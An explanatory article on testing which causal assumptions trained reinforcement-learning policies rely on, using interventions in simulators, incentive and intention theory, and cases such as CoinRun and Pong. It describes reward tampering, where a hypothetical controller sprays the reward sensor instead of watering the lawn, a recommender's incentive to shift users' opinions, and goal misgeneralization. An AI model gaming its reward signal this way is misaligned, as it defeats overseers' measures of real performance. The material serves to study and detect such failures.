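# Finding the causal assumptions a trained policy relies on before it is deployed

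## What does it mean for a policy to rely on a causal assumption?

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by running it in an environment, scoring the outcome with a number called the reward, and adjusting the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The environment consists of variables that affect one another, such as the speed of a car, the colour of a traffic light and the friction of the road. A policy's causal assumptions are the claims about what causes what in the environment that must hold for the policy to do well. For example, a driving policy that enters a junction on green does well only if red lights make the cross traffic stop.

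A high reward does not show which assumptions a policy depends on. A policy can score perfectly in training while responding to the wrong variable or getting its results in a way its designers didn't intend. Researchers state this problem precisely using concepts from causal inference, the study of how to work out the effects of actions. The example of a garden sprinkler is enough to introduce most of these concepts.

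### The sprinkler as a causal model

*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) describes an AI agent that controls a sprinkler. The example can be drawn as a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with added nodes for an agent's decision and its utility. It has five variables: the month (M), rain (R), the wetness of the lawn (W), the decision whether to run the sprinkler (D), and the utility (U), a number the agent has to maximise. Arrows show direct influence, except for the arrow from M to D, which shows that the agent observes the month before it decides. The month affects the chance of rain (M → R), and both rain and the sprinkler wet the lawn (R → W, D → W). Utility goes up if the lawn is wet (W → U) and down if the sprinkler runs (D → U), which discourages watering after rain. In training, the reward serves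 as the utility.

The diagram doesn't specify how each influence works. A structural causal model does this with equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and noise, which represents everything outside the model. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives every variable except the decision an equation. Choosing a policy supplies the missing equation. The result is an ordinary causal model that includes the policy, and one can run experiments on it.

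The basic experiment is an intervention, written do(X = x). It replaces the equation for X with the constant x and lets the rest of the system run as before. Setting a variable differs from seeing it take a value. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2025) illustrates this with another sprinkler, which a weather sensor turns on when it is sunny. Anyone who sees it running can infer that the sun is out, but turning it on by hand does not change the weather. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sorts causal questions into seeing, doing and imagining. A seeing question is how probable rain is given that the sprinkler is off. A doing question is whether the lawn gets wet if somebody turns the sprinkler on. An imagining question is whether the lawn would have been dry without the sprinkler, given that the sprinkler in fact ran and the lawn is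 wet.

Interventions can also describe new environments. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) model a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training environment and a later one, as an intervention on the training environment. A drought is the intervention do(R = 0), under which no rain falls but the months pass as usual and water still wets grass. As Richens and Everitt admit, this description fits some shifts poorly, including those that introduce variables the model never contained. They measure how badly a policy performs in an environment by its regret, which is the expected utility of the best possible policy there minus that of the policy in question.

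### Three controllers

A few additions to the example make room for two different ways of going wrong. Lawn humidity has to become two variables, because a controller can measure the lawn only before it decides and can change it only afterwards. So let H be the humidity at dawn and W the humidity in the evening. Let S be the evening reading of a humidity sensor on a post, and suppose that the training system computes the reward from S, since it has no other access to the lawn. The sprinkler has three settings: off, on, and a short burst that hits the sensor and misses the grass. The equations are:

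- R = rain overnight, depending on the month M and on noise
- H = 1 if it rained, otherwise 0
- D = off, on or burst, as the policy chooses after observing M and H
- W = 1 if H = 1 or D = on, otherwise 0
- S = 1 if W = 1 or D = burst, otherwise 0
- U = S minus the cost of water: 0 for off, 0.3 for on, 0.1 for a burst

Half the months are in the wet season and half are in the dry season. In the training years, it rained every night in the wet season and never at night in the dry season.

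The calendar controller turns the sprinkler on in dry-season months and leaves it off otherwise. The humidity controller turns it on whenever the lawn is dry at dawn, which is what the designers wanted. The sensor-wetting controller also checks the lawn at dawn, but if the lawn is dry, it sprays a burst of water at the sensor. The table gives each controller's average daily reward and the share of evenings when the lawn is wet, in training and in a drought.

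| Controller | Reward in training | Lawn wet in training | Reward in drought | Lawn wet in drought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 0.85 | 100% | 0.35 | 50% |
| Humidity | 0.85 | 100% | 0.70 | 100% |
| Sensor-wetting | 0.95 | 50% | 0.90 | 0% |

The calendar and humidity controllers earn the same reward in training, and they would do so whatever the particular numbers were. If two variables X and Y are equal in every training episode, then g(X) = g(Y) for any rule g, so a policy that applies g to X takes the same actions as one that applies g to Y, with the same outcomes and rewards. Only an episode in which X and Y differ can distinguish the two policies, so more episodes from the same environment don't help. If training never includes such an episode, someone has to create one by intervening. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021)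 built this kind of coincidence into a maze, where the type of floor always matched the side that held the reward.

The training reward is misleading for the sensor-wetting controller because it scores this policy, which neglects the lawn, above one that looks after it. The controller's regret is zero under the training reward. If the training system had computed utility from the lawn itself, the same controller would have averaged 0.45 against a best possible 0.85, a regret of 0.40. A regret figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which utility it was computed from.

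Goals can coincide in training just as variables can. Without the burst setting, "keep the lawn wet" and "keep the sensor wet" lead to exactly the same behaviour. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call this goal-environment ambiguity: two utility functions are ambiguous in a training environment if they have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution used in training. In their example, a model learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would write, and these predictions differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under such ambiguity, a training method that could output any policy that is optimal in training may output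 one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The result doesn't give the probability of this happening, and it doesn't cover a training method that reliably favours one of the tied policies over the other.

### Cues

A cue is a variable whose value changes what the policy does. *Agent Incentives* defines this precisely. A policy responds to X if some intervention do(X = x) changes the decision under some setting ε of the noise. In symbols, D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε), where D(ε) is the decision without the intervention and D_x(ε) is the decision with it.

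A policy relies on a cue if the cue affects its actions in at least one setting. For example, a controller that uses the month only when the humidity reading is missing still relies on the month, but this won't show up in a test where the reading is never missing.

The definition also counts indirect responses, so under it the humidity controller responds to the month too. Changing a wet-season month to a dry-season one stops the rain and dries out the lawn, so the controller turns the sprinkler on. Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school. Race influences which school a student attends, so the predictor responds to race even though race is not one of its inputs. To tell the calendar controller from the humidity controller, one has to change the month while holding the dawn humidity fixed, which changes only the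 calendar controller's decision.

Whether a cue is spurious depends on the environment as well as the policy. A spurious feature is a variable that accompanied success in training but does not cause it. The month is a mild case, because it has some influence on the lawn through rain. But once the controller has the dawn humidity, the month makes no further difference to what watering will achieve. Everitt and colleagues call such an input a nonrequisite observation, and show that there is always an optimal policy that doesn't use it. Training can still produce a different optimal policy that does, which is how the calendar controller can come about. They use the term response incentive for a variable that *all* optimal policies respond to, so an incentive, unlike a cue, is a property of the task rather than of one particular policy.

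### Levers

A lever is a variable the policy acts to change because of the effects that change will have. Some tasks, which Richens and Everitt call unmediated, have no levers because the decision doesn't affect the utility through the environment. For example, a loss function compares an image classifier's label with the correct one, but the label doesn't change the image. The sprinkler task is mediated, as are nearly all tasks in games, driving and robotics.

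*Agent Incentives* approaches levers through the instrumental control incentive. In words: if the agent could choose its decision's effect on X separately from all the decision's other effects, would that choice matter to its utility? Formally, the incentive exists in a given situation if, for every optimal policy, the expected utility changes when X alone takes the value it would have had under some other decision d:

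E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

On a dry morning in the garden, adding the burst setting moves the control incentive from the lawn, which the designers care about, to the sensor that measures it. With the setting available, the burst is the optimal decision and gives a utility of 0.9. If the sensor had the reading it would have had with the sprinkler off, but the penalty for the burst still applied, utility would fall to −0.1, so there is a control incentive on the sensor. There is none on the lawn, because the burst has already wetted the sensor and utility stays at 0.9 whether the evening lawn is wet or dry. Without the burst setting, the optimal decision is full watering, which gives a utility of 0.7. Giving the lawn the humidity it would have had with the sprinkler off would lower that to −0.3, so there is a control incentive on the lawn.

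The graph form of the test needs no numbers. A diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on X, meaning that some choice of equations would produce one, exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to the utility, D → X → U, where each arrow may stand for several steps. The actual equations may not produce the incentive even when the path exists, as the lawn in the garden with the burst setting shows. Rain fails the test because no path leads from the sprinkler to the weather, even though the controller would gain if it could make rain fall. *Agent Incentives* uses a separate term, value of control, for variables that would be useful to control whether or not the decision can affect them. An earlier version of the theory did not separate value of control from instrumental control incentives, and *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020)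 criticises it for overstating the incentives that shape a policy.

The test needs only the diagram, so designers can apply it before training and can sometimes remove a path. In Everitt and colleagues' main example, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. One path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to shift those opinions. Designers can cut that path by instead rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model predicts for the user with their original opinions. In the garden example, a cover that keeps the jet off the sensor cuts D → S but leaves the wanted path through the lawn. People must decide which paths are wanted, because the graph doesn't show this.

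Control incentives concern what every optimal policy has reason to influence, but a trained policy need not be optimal. For example, the humidity controller in a garden with a burst setting waters the lawn, even though the incentive is to control the sensor. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention in a way that applies to one policy at a time. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for it were that outcome guaranteed under the other action too. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still have a reason to start the fire if the car's destruction were guaranteed, but not if the money were, so he intended to get the money and did not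 intend to destroy the car.

Likewise, on a dry morning the sprinkler burst is worth 0.9 to the sensor-wetting controller. If the sensor were guaranteed to be wet, leaving the sprinkler off would be worth 1, so the controller intends the wet sensor. If full watering also leaves a puddle on the path, the puddle is a side effect, because guaranteeing it would not make leaving the sprinkler off any better. Agents also do not intend outcomes that would have happened whatever they did, so no controller intends the wet lawn after a rainy night. Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graph test as the control incentive, which is a directed path from the decision through the outcome to the utility.

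Applying the definition directly requires knowing the agent's utility, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, which fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent behaves optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain, which are demanding conditions for a real system. An intervention meant to fix one outcome can also alter other things the policy responds to, as one of their trials may show. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have revealed what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being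 helpful and being harmless.

### Two readings of "assumption"

The behavioural test has a further problem with trained controllers whose weights are frozen. If the sensor is glued to "wet", the sensor-wetting controller will keep firing bursts every dry morning, because nothing it observes has changed. If it is retrained with the glued sensor, the bursts will stop, since they now use water and gain nothing. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would have adopted a different policy if its actions had had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues think most reinforcement learning policies resemble the thermostat,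 because the adaptation happens in training and the frozen network by itself generally does not qualify as an agent.

An "assumption" can be either a condition that the policy needs in order to do well or a belief represented inside the agent. Even a lookup table has assumptions in the first sense. If the calendar controller were a list of twelve entries, one per month, it would still need the rain to follow the calendar. In the second sense, the controller assumes that July is dry if its network contains an estimate that July is dry and uses it to choose, so that changing the estimate would change the choice. Good performance shows only that the condition held. *General agents contain world models* (2025) does not treat a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a world model, a model that predicts how the environment changes, because such a policy might take the same action in every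 state.

A looser way of talking about belief falls between these two. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe an agent as behaving *as if* it had a certain model of the world, without making any claim about its actual cognitive architecture. This subjective model is the one that best explains the agent's choices, whether or not it is true. They also prove that an agent's behaviour is often consistent with several such models. Finding the right one could reveal which parts of its environment an agent considers safe to manipulate, as Ceriscioli (2026) points out in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*.

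The conditions under which a policy succeeds can differ from the true causal structure, and so can the policy's subjective model. Friedl and colleagues write M* for the causal model of the real environment and M^A for the agent's own model. Ward and colleagues use an example from the philosophy of action in which the two differ. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when nerves make him lose control of the car, and he runs over and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so he did not intend this death, although he caused it and had wanted his uncle dead. An analyst who knew only the true model would wrongly conclude that Louis saw hitting the pedestrian as a way to kill his uncle.

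Friedl and colleagues assume that M* and M^A contain the same variables and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. They acknowledge that assuming shared variables is a simplification. A sprinkler controller trained on camera images might have no internal variable for humidity, only some mixture of colour, shadow and time of day that tracked humidity in the garden where it learned.

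## How do interventions in a simulator show what drives a policy?

Many reinforcement learning policies train in a simulator, a program that computes how the environment responds to each action. An analyst can later use the same program to test the trained policy by changing something in the simulated world and letting the policy run on from there. In the garden, for example, the analyst could tell the calendar controller from the humidity controller by setting the month to July on a morning when the lawn is already wet.

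Déletang and colleagues built a general procedure around such tests and tried it on six small problems. Their analyst treats the network as a black box, and can run the policy and change its environment but knows nothing about its training.

### From one rollout to a causal model

A rollout is one simulated run of the policy in an environment. Chance enters it in several places, such as the starting positions of objects and the policy's own choices, which are often partly random. The procedure moves all of this chance into a single random seed, ω. Once the analyst fixes the seed, four functions determine every step:

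- w_t = W(w_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, ω), the state of the world
- o_t = O(w_t, ω), what the policy observes
- m_t = M(m_{t−1}, o_t, ω), the policy's memory
- a_t = A(m_t, ω), the policy's action

The analyst can then replay a rollout exactly, rewind it to any step, set a variable to a new value and let the run continue. This creates a second branch with the same past and the same random draws as the first, so if the two branches end differently, the change caused the difference.

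One pair of branches covers only one case, so the analyst repeats the experiment with many seeds, typically for about 1,000 rollouts. Before collecting them, the analyst picks a few variables that express a hypothesis, such as the type of floor and the exit an agent takes, and draws a causal graph that connects them. The analyst then uses the rollouts to estimate the probability of each value of a variable given the values of its direct causes. The estimates start from a flat prior, which treats all outcomes as equally likely before any data are collected. For a variable with two outcomes, k occurrences in n rollouts give an estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2).

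Some interventions force an event that the system would never produce by itself, such as lava appearing next to the agent. These need their own rollouts, starting from the forced event, because ordinary rollouts don't show what happens after it. After estimating the causal model's probabilities from the rollouts, the analyst can use the model to answer questions about what observations imply, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened if something had been different. Déletang and colleagues recommend also checking the answers in the simulator, in case the causal graph is wrong.

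### Grass and sand

The first problem uses a T-shaped maze with a floor of grass or sand and a reward pill at one end of the crossbar. The agent walks up the stem and turns left or right, and the episode ends when it reaches either end. Agent A trained only in mazes that paired grass with a pill on the left and sand with a pill on the right. Agent B trained in all four combinations of floor and pill position. The written description of the set-up reverses Agent A's pairing, but the published results make sense only if grass goes with left.

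In matched mazes, both agents find the pill about 99% of the time. To tell the agents apart, the analysts picked one of the two matched mazes at random and then decided at random whether to move the pill to the other side. They used the same procedure to intervene on the floor.

| Agent's turn | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Left, when the pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Right, when the pill happens to be on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
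| Left, when the analyst puts the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Right, when the analyst puts the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Left, when the analyst makes the floor grass | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Right, when the analyst makes the floor sand | 0.987 | 0.497 |

When the pill's location no longer depends on the floor, agent A goes to the pill about half the time and agent B nearly always does. Setting the floor determines where agent A goes but leaves agent B at chance. Agent B's score of 0.996 probably means it never failed. A thousand rollouts give about 250 for each combination of floor and side, and with the flat prior, 250 successes in 250 attempts give a score of 251/252, or 0.996.

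The first and third rows of the table come from two similar formulas. Let T be the agent's turn, R the side with the pill and F the floor. The probability that the agent turns left, given that the pill happens to be on the left, is

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f | R = left).

The probability that it turns left if someone puts the pill there is

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f).

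The second is called the adjustment formula. Both formulas average the agent's rates of turning left on grass and on sand when the pill is on the left, but they weight the two rates differently. In matched mazes the floor is always grass when the pill is on the left, so the first formula gives grass a weight of 1. The adjustment formula weights each floor by how common it is overall, which is about half. Agent A turns left on grass and right on sand wherever the pill is, so its average under the adjustment formula is close to (1 + 0)/2. An agent that followed only the floor would score 0.536 and 0.473 if about 53% of the sampled mazes had grass floors.

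Matched mazes never combine sand with a pill on the left, so recordings from them provide no data for that term of the formula. An analyst who relied on those recordings would have to use the flat prior's estimate of 0.5 for the missing term, and the formula would then give 0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.75, for both agents. To measure the term, the analyst has to build mazes with sand and a pill on the left.

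Moving the pill shows that agent A doesn't follow it, but not what agent A follows instead. In this maze, it was easy to see that the feature was the floor, but Déletang and colleagues warn that finding the responsible feature can be much harder than discovering that there is one.

### Memory, range and three other problems

The same procedure can show where a policy stores information. In the floor-memory problem, a tile at the start of a corridor indicates which way the agent should turn at the far end, and the agent sees only the tiles right next to it. One agent has a memory layer in its network and the other has none, yet both end up on the correct side at least 97% of the time. The analysts suspected that the agent without memory walked along the wall on the correct side as a reminder. To test this, they moved each agent to the opposite wall partway down the corridor. The agent with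 memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. The agent without memory did so with probability 0.107 after a grass tile and 0.004 after a sand tile, which shows that it used its own position to decide which way to turn.

The pick-up problem tests whether a skill learned in one part of a room carries over to the rest. Two agents learned to collect a reward in a square room, one with the reward anywhere and the other with the reward always in the southern quarter. In tests with the reward in the south, the first agent succeeds with probability 0.988 and the second with probability 0.965. With the reward in the north, the first still scores 0.985, but the second falls to 0.230. The second scores 0.507 in the east and 0.711 in the west. These results show where the second agent fails but not why, since a policy that heads south out of habit and one that never learned to navigate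 the north could both produce them.

In another problem, the analyst can't rerun the agent. It has picked up a red pill in a room whose left gate is open, and the question is whether it would have picked red if the right gate had been open instead. Déletang and colleagues trained one reference agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be either type. Under that assumption, the probability that it would have picked red is 0.992. This number depends on the choice of reference agents, and nobody can check it by experiment without access to the agent.

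In the mimic problem, two agents, red and blue, step left or right at the same moment, and one copies the other. If the analyst only observes, the probability that blue is the leader stays at 0.5, however they move. If the analyst forces red to step left, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.823 when blue steps right and falls to 0.361 when blue also steps left.

The last problem traces a path of influence. A reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and the room contains a key. One agent trained with both open and closed doors, and the other only with closed ones. Both nearly always get the reward. To measure how the door (D) affects the reward (R) by way of the key (K), Déletang and colleagues chain two interventions:

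f(D = d) = Σ_k P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) · P(K = k | do(D = d)).

Closing the door instead of opening it raises f by 0.234 for the first agent and by 0.001 for the second, which takes the key either way. The 0.234 reflects how much the first agent's decision to take the key depends on the door. It is not a difference in actual reward, because the first agent gets the reward 99.5% of the time when the door is open.

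### Testing for a lever

Most of these tests find cues by changing a variable and recording how the policy responds. Recording what the policy affects isn't enough to find levers. For example, every burst from the sprinkler wets both the sensor and the post that holds it, but only the sensor's wetness matters to the controller.

The analyst has to alter the action's effect on a variable. They can cut the link so that the action no longer affects the variable, reverse the effect, or make the outcome happen whatever the policy does. The third option is the idea behind the behavioural test of intention by Ward and colleagues. If the policy was taking the action for the sake of that variable, it should stop, because the action no longer serves that purpose. If the effect on the variable was only a side effect, the policy should keep taking the action.

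The table applies this to the garden. It shows the reward for each sprinkler setting on a dry morning.

| Change to the garden | Off | On | Burst | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Burst |
| A cover keeps the jet off the sensor | 0 | 0.7 | −0.1 | On |
| The sensor is stuck on "wet" | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Off |
| The sensor's readings are reversed | 1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | Off |
| Plastic wrap keeps the post dry | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Burst |

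A controller that adapts to each change stops using the burst in the three cases that interfere with the sensor, but keeps using it when only the post stays dry. This shows that the burst works through the sensor.

Supplying an outcome takes care because it may cause other outcomes too. Suppose the analyst waters the lawn by hand every evening. The wet lawn makes the sensor read "wet", so the controller stops its bursts, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that it had been spraying to wet the lawn. To avoid this mistake, the analyst has to disconnect the sensor from the lawn first. The burst then remains the best setting no matter how wet the grass is.

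An agent may also act for several reasons at once. In Ward and colleagues' example, Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. If the deduction were guaranteed, she might still donate for the other two reasons, so a test that guarantees one outcome at a time could miss all three. Their full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would remove the agent's reason to act. They concede that checking every possible set is infeasible in practice.

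Kenton and colleagues generalize the lever test. They pair every variable with a mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its direct causes. An ordinary intervention sets a variable's value in a single episode after training. A mechanism intervention changes the variable's mechanism in every episode, so the agent can take the change into account when it chooses a policy.

Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, moves that way with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes the ice so that p = 0.25, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the ice will start choosing left. This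 shows that the mouse picks a direction for the sake of something the ice affects.

To test whether the mouse values its position as an end in itself, the experimenter next makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up and varies the ice again. The mouse now has no reason to respond to the ice, so its position had mattered only as a way of getting cheese (a lever, in the terms used here).

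Kenton and colleagues turn such comparisons into an algorithm that varies one variable or mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed and records what responds. It then uses the results to identify which variables are decisions and which are utilities. They prove that the algorithm identifies these correctly under several conditions, including that the agent chooses optimally after every change and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. A trained network would meet the first condition only roughly, and most simulators would need extra programming to meet the second.

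Mechanism interventions can reveal a dependence that an influence diagram misses. In the diagram of the recommender, rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones removes the path through the user's changed opinions. But Kenton and colleagues point out that the click predictor may have learned from past users, whose opinions had shifted in response to the posts they saw. If people reacted to posts differently, the predictor would be different, and so would the policy trained on it. The system would then be adapting to the way its posts change people's opinions, which is what the designers wanted to prevent.

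### Telling the policy or retraining it

The lever test works only if the policy has a way to adapt to the change. A frozen controller whose inputs don't show that the sensor is stuck will keep spraying it, so the analyst has to either include the change in the policy's inputs or retrain the policy.

Sometimes the policy can see the change. The key-door problem works as a lever test because the agent can see when the door is already open and the key isn't needed. The agent trained with both open and closed doors takes the key with probability 0.998 when the door is closed and 0.513 when it is open. The agent trained only with closed doors takes it with probability 0.996 even when the door is open. This second agent may still take the key in order to open the door, although the test, read literally, implies that it doesn't, because training never gave it an occasion to learn that an open door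 makes the key unnecessary. When a policy keeps taking an action after the change, the lever may be absent, or the policy may not have learned what the change implies.

With a language model, the analyst can describe the change in words. In one trial by Ward and colleagues, a user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. In another trial, GPT-4 had the goal of making the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. The apple is a useful control because it shows that mentioning a fruit was not enough to stop the hints. The trial with the instructions for C-4 could have used a similar control.

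For most other policies, the analyst has to retrain. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) retrained agents to test whether learning algorithms exploit their influence on their own future inputs. In one test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward in the current round and raises it in the next. The agent's objective counts only the current round, so it should always defect. Ordinary training usually produced defection, but the agents often learned to cooperate when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best.

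Krueger and colleagues then rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none of them met the results of its own earlier moves. The cooperation went away, which is good evidence that the learners had cooperated because of the effect on later rounds. The same rotation did not work well in a simulated news recommender, so it can be hard to separate a learner from the results of its earlier moves.

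A retrained policy may also fail to respond because of the training algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that some common algorithms, including a form of Q-learning, produce policies that ignore any change made to their chosen action before it takes effect.

Retraining shows which variables influence the training process as a whole, which is a further drawback for anyone who must approve one particular network. Suppose the humidity controller, which waters the lawn and never sprays the sensor, is retrained with the sensor stuck on "wet". Its reward comes from the sensor, so with enough training it will learn to leave the sprinkler off, just as the sensor-wetting controller does. The test gives the same result for both policies, although only one was exploiting the sensor.

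### Perturbing the policy's actions

The tests so far check whether a suspected influence, such as a floor, a wall or a sensor, affects the policy. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with the return (the total reward over an episode) and searches for what drives it.

They add a small random shift to each action before the simulator carries it out. A motor might push slightly harder than the policy chose at one step and slightly less hard at the next. The shifts are large enough to have a measurable effect but small enough to leave the policy's usual behaviour recognisable. For each task, they drew 100,000 patterns of shifts and ran 100 episodes with each pattern, or ten million episodes per task.

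From these data they learn a causal model with only two variables, a cause Z and the return Y, where Y is a linear function of Z plus noise. One function, τ, maps all the states and actions of an episode to the single number Z. A second function, ω, maps a pattern of shifts in the actions to a single shift of Z. Training adjusts τ, ω and the small model until two procedures give roughly the same distribution of Z and Y. The first shifts the actions, runs the full simulator and applies τ to the result. The second uses ω to convert the same shifts into a shift of Z and applies it directly to the small model.

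Kekić and colleagues keep τ readable because it contains the explanation. It adds up separate contributions from each variable at each time step, which an analyst can plot as a heat map. They also prove that, for a certain class of systems, at most one choice of τ and ω makes the two routes agree exactly for every possible shift, apart from differences in scale and offset. The proof doesn't guarantee that such a choice exists for a given robot or game.

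One test of the method used policies that swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. One policy did better when it swung the pendulum clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. For another, according to the learned model, more torque in the negative direction late in the episode would raise the return. This policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then had to take it through a full turn. In a simulation of a robot arm playing table tennis, the method found that the arm lost reward when it swung forward too early. It also singled out balls that came towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. An analysis of 400 missed balls supported this.

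These findings show what makes the policy succeed or fail, not what it responds to. The ball's path appears in Z because some balls are harder to return, and it would appear there even if the arm ignored the ball and made the same swing every time. Testing whether the arm uses the ball's position as a cue would require changing the position and watching the arm. The method's strength is that it can reveal a problem nobody had thought to test for, such as the pendulum's bad side.

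### What the analyst has to supply

Every method here needs a list of variables. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that one knows how to measure and set, and that are logically independent, so that setting one never rules out a value of another. If the list leaves out the agent's utility but includes the direct causes of that utility, their algorithm will label those causes as utilities. An analyst who listed the garden's sensor but left out the reward would conclude that a wet sensor is the controller's end goal. The method of Kekić and colleagues needs less guesswork about which variables matter, but it still works on recorded quantities such as angles and speeds. For a policy that sees only camera images, another method would first have to turn the pixels into such variables.

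Coming up with hypotheses and experiments takes a lot of work, and Déletang and colleagues did not see how to automate it. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) automates part of this work for a narrow class of agents. Its program has an agent carry out sequences of instructions in a simulator and report what happened, then builds a causal model from the reports. The program assumes that the environment is deterministic, fully observable and governed by fixed rules.

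The other requirement is a simulator that can set the variables on the list. Without one, an analyst can still fit a causal graph to recordings of the policy. *CausalXRL* (2026) does this with 200 recorded episodes per agent in games such as LunarLander. It presents the graphs as stand-ins for the policy's behaviour in those episodes and makes no claim about the policy's internal reasoning. But for agent A in its matched mazes, a graph with an arrow from the pill to the turn would fit the recordings as well as one with an arrow from the floor to the turn.

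Even a simulator may not allow the intervention that matters. If the garden's simulator contains only weather from the training years, when the lawn was dry every July morning, somebody will have to rewrite it before the analyst can test the calendar controller on a wet lawn in July.

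## What have such tests found in games, driving and robots?

Déletang and colleagues deliberately put the misleading coincidence in their maze. Standard games and recordings of human drivers also contain such coincidences, and people often don't notice them until a policy goes wrong.

### The coin in CoinRun

One of the best-known early cases comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and dodges enemies to reach a coin, which is always at the right end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on these levels, then tested it on others with the coin in a random place. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Both goals had led to the same place in training, so the reward was the same whichever one the agent learned. A simulated mouse trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner still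 went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

An agent that runs to the right will pick up some coins by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may be due only to the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses an invisible coin as its baseline, to measure how often an agent that ignores coins would collect one anyway. The trained agents missed visible coins less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have had some effect on them.

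The error became rarer as the researchers placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that collected coins anywhere in the level after training with them spread over only the rightmost 20%, which was enough variation to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The game's program controls the opponent's paddle, moving it up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The paddle's height therefore almost always matches the ball's.

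*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that its Pong agent relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The researchers could see this because the agent makes decisions with a decision tree that people can read. The ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable signal. They tested whether the agent relied on that paddle in two modified games, including one in which the opponent was invisible but kept playing.

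Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, turned such changes into a test suite. In their "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still after returning the ball until the agent has hit the ball back. The source code of Atari games isn't public, so they intervene by overwriting the game's memory while it runs. They have to overwrite the right memory cell, because Pong stores the opponent's position in two cells, and changing one of them has no effect as the game replaces the value at the next step.

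Agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 16.0 in the original game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent, on a scale from −21 to 21. Agents trained against the lazy opponent from the start reached 18.1, so the modified game is no harder to master.

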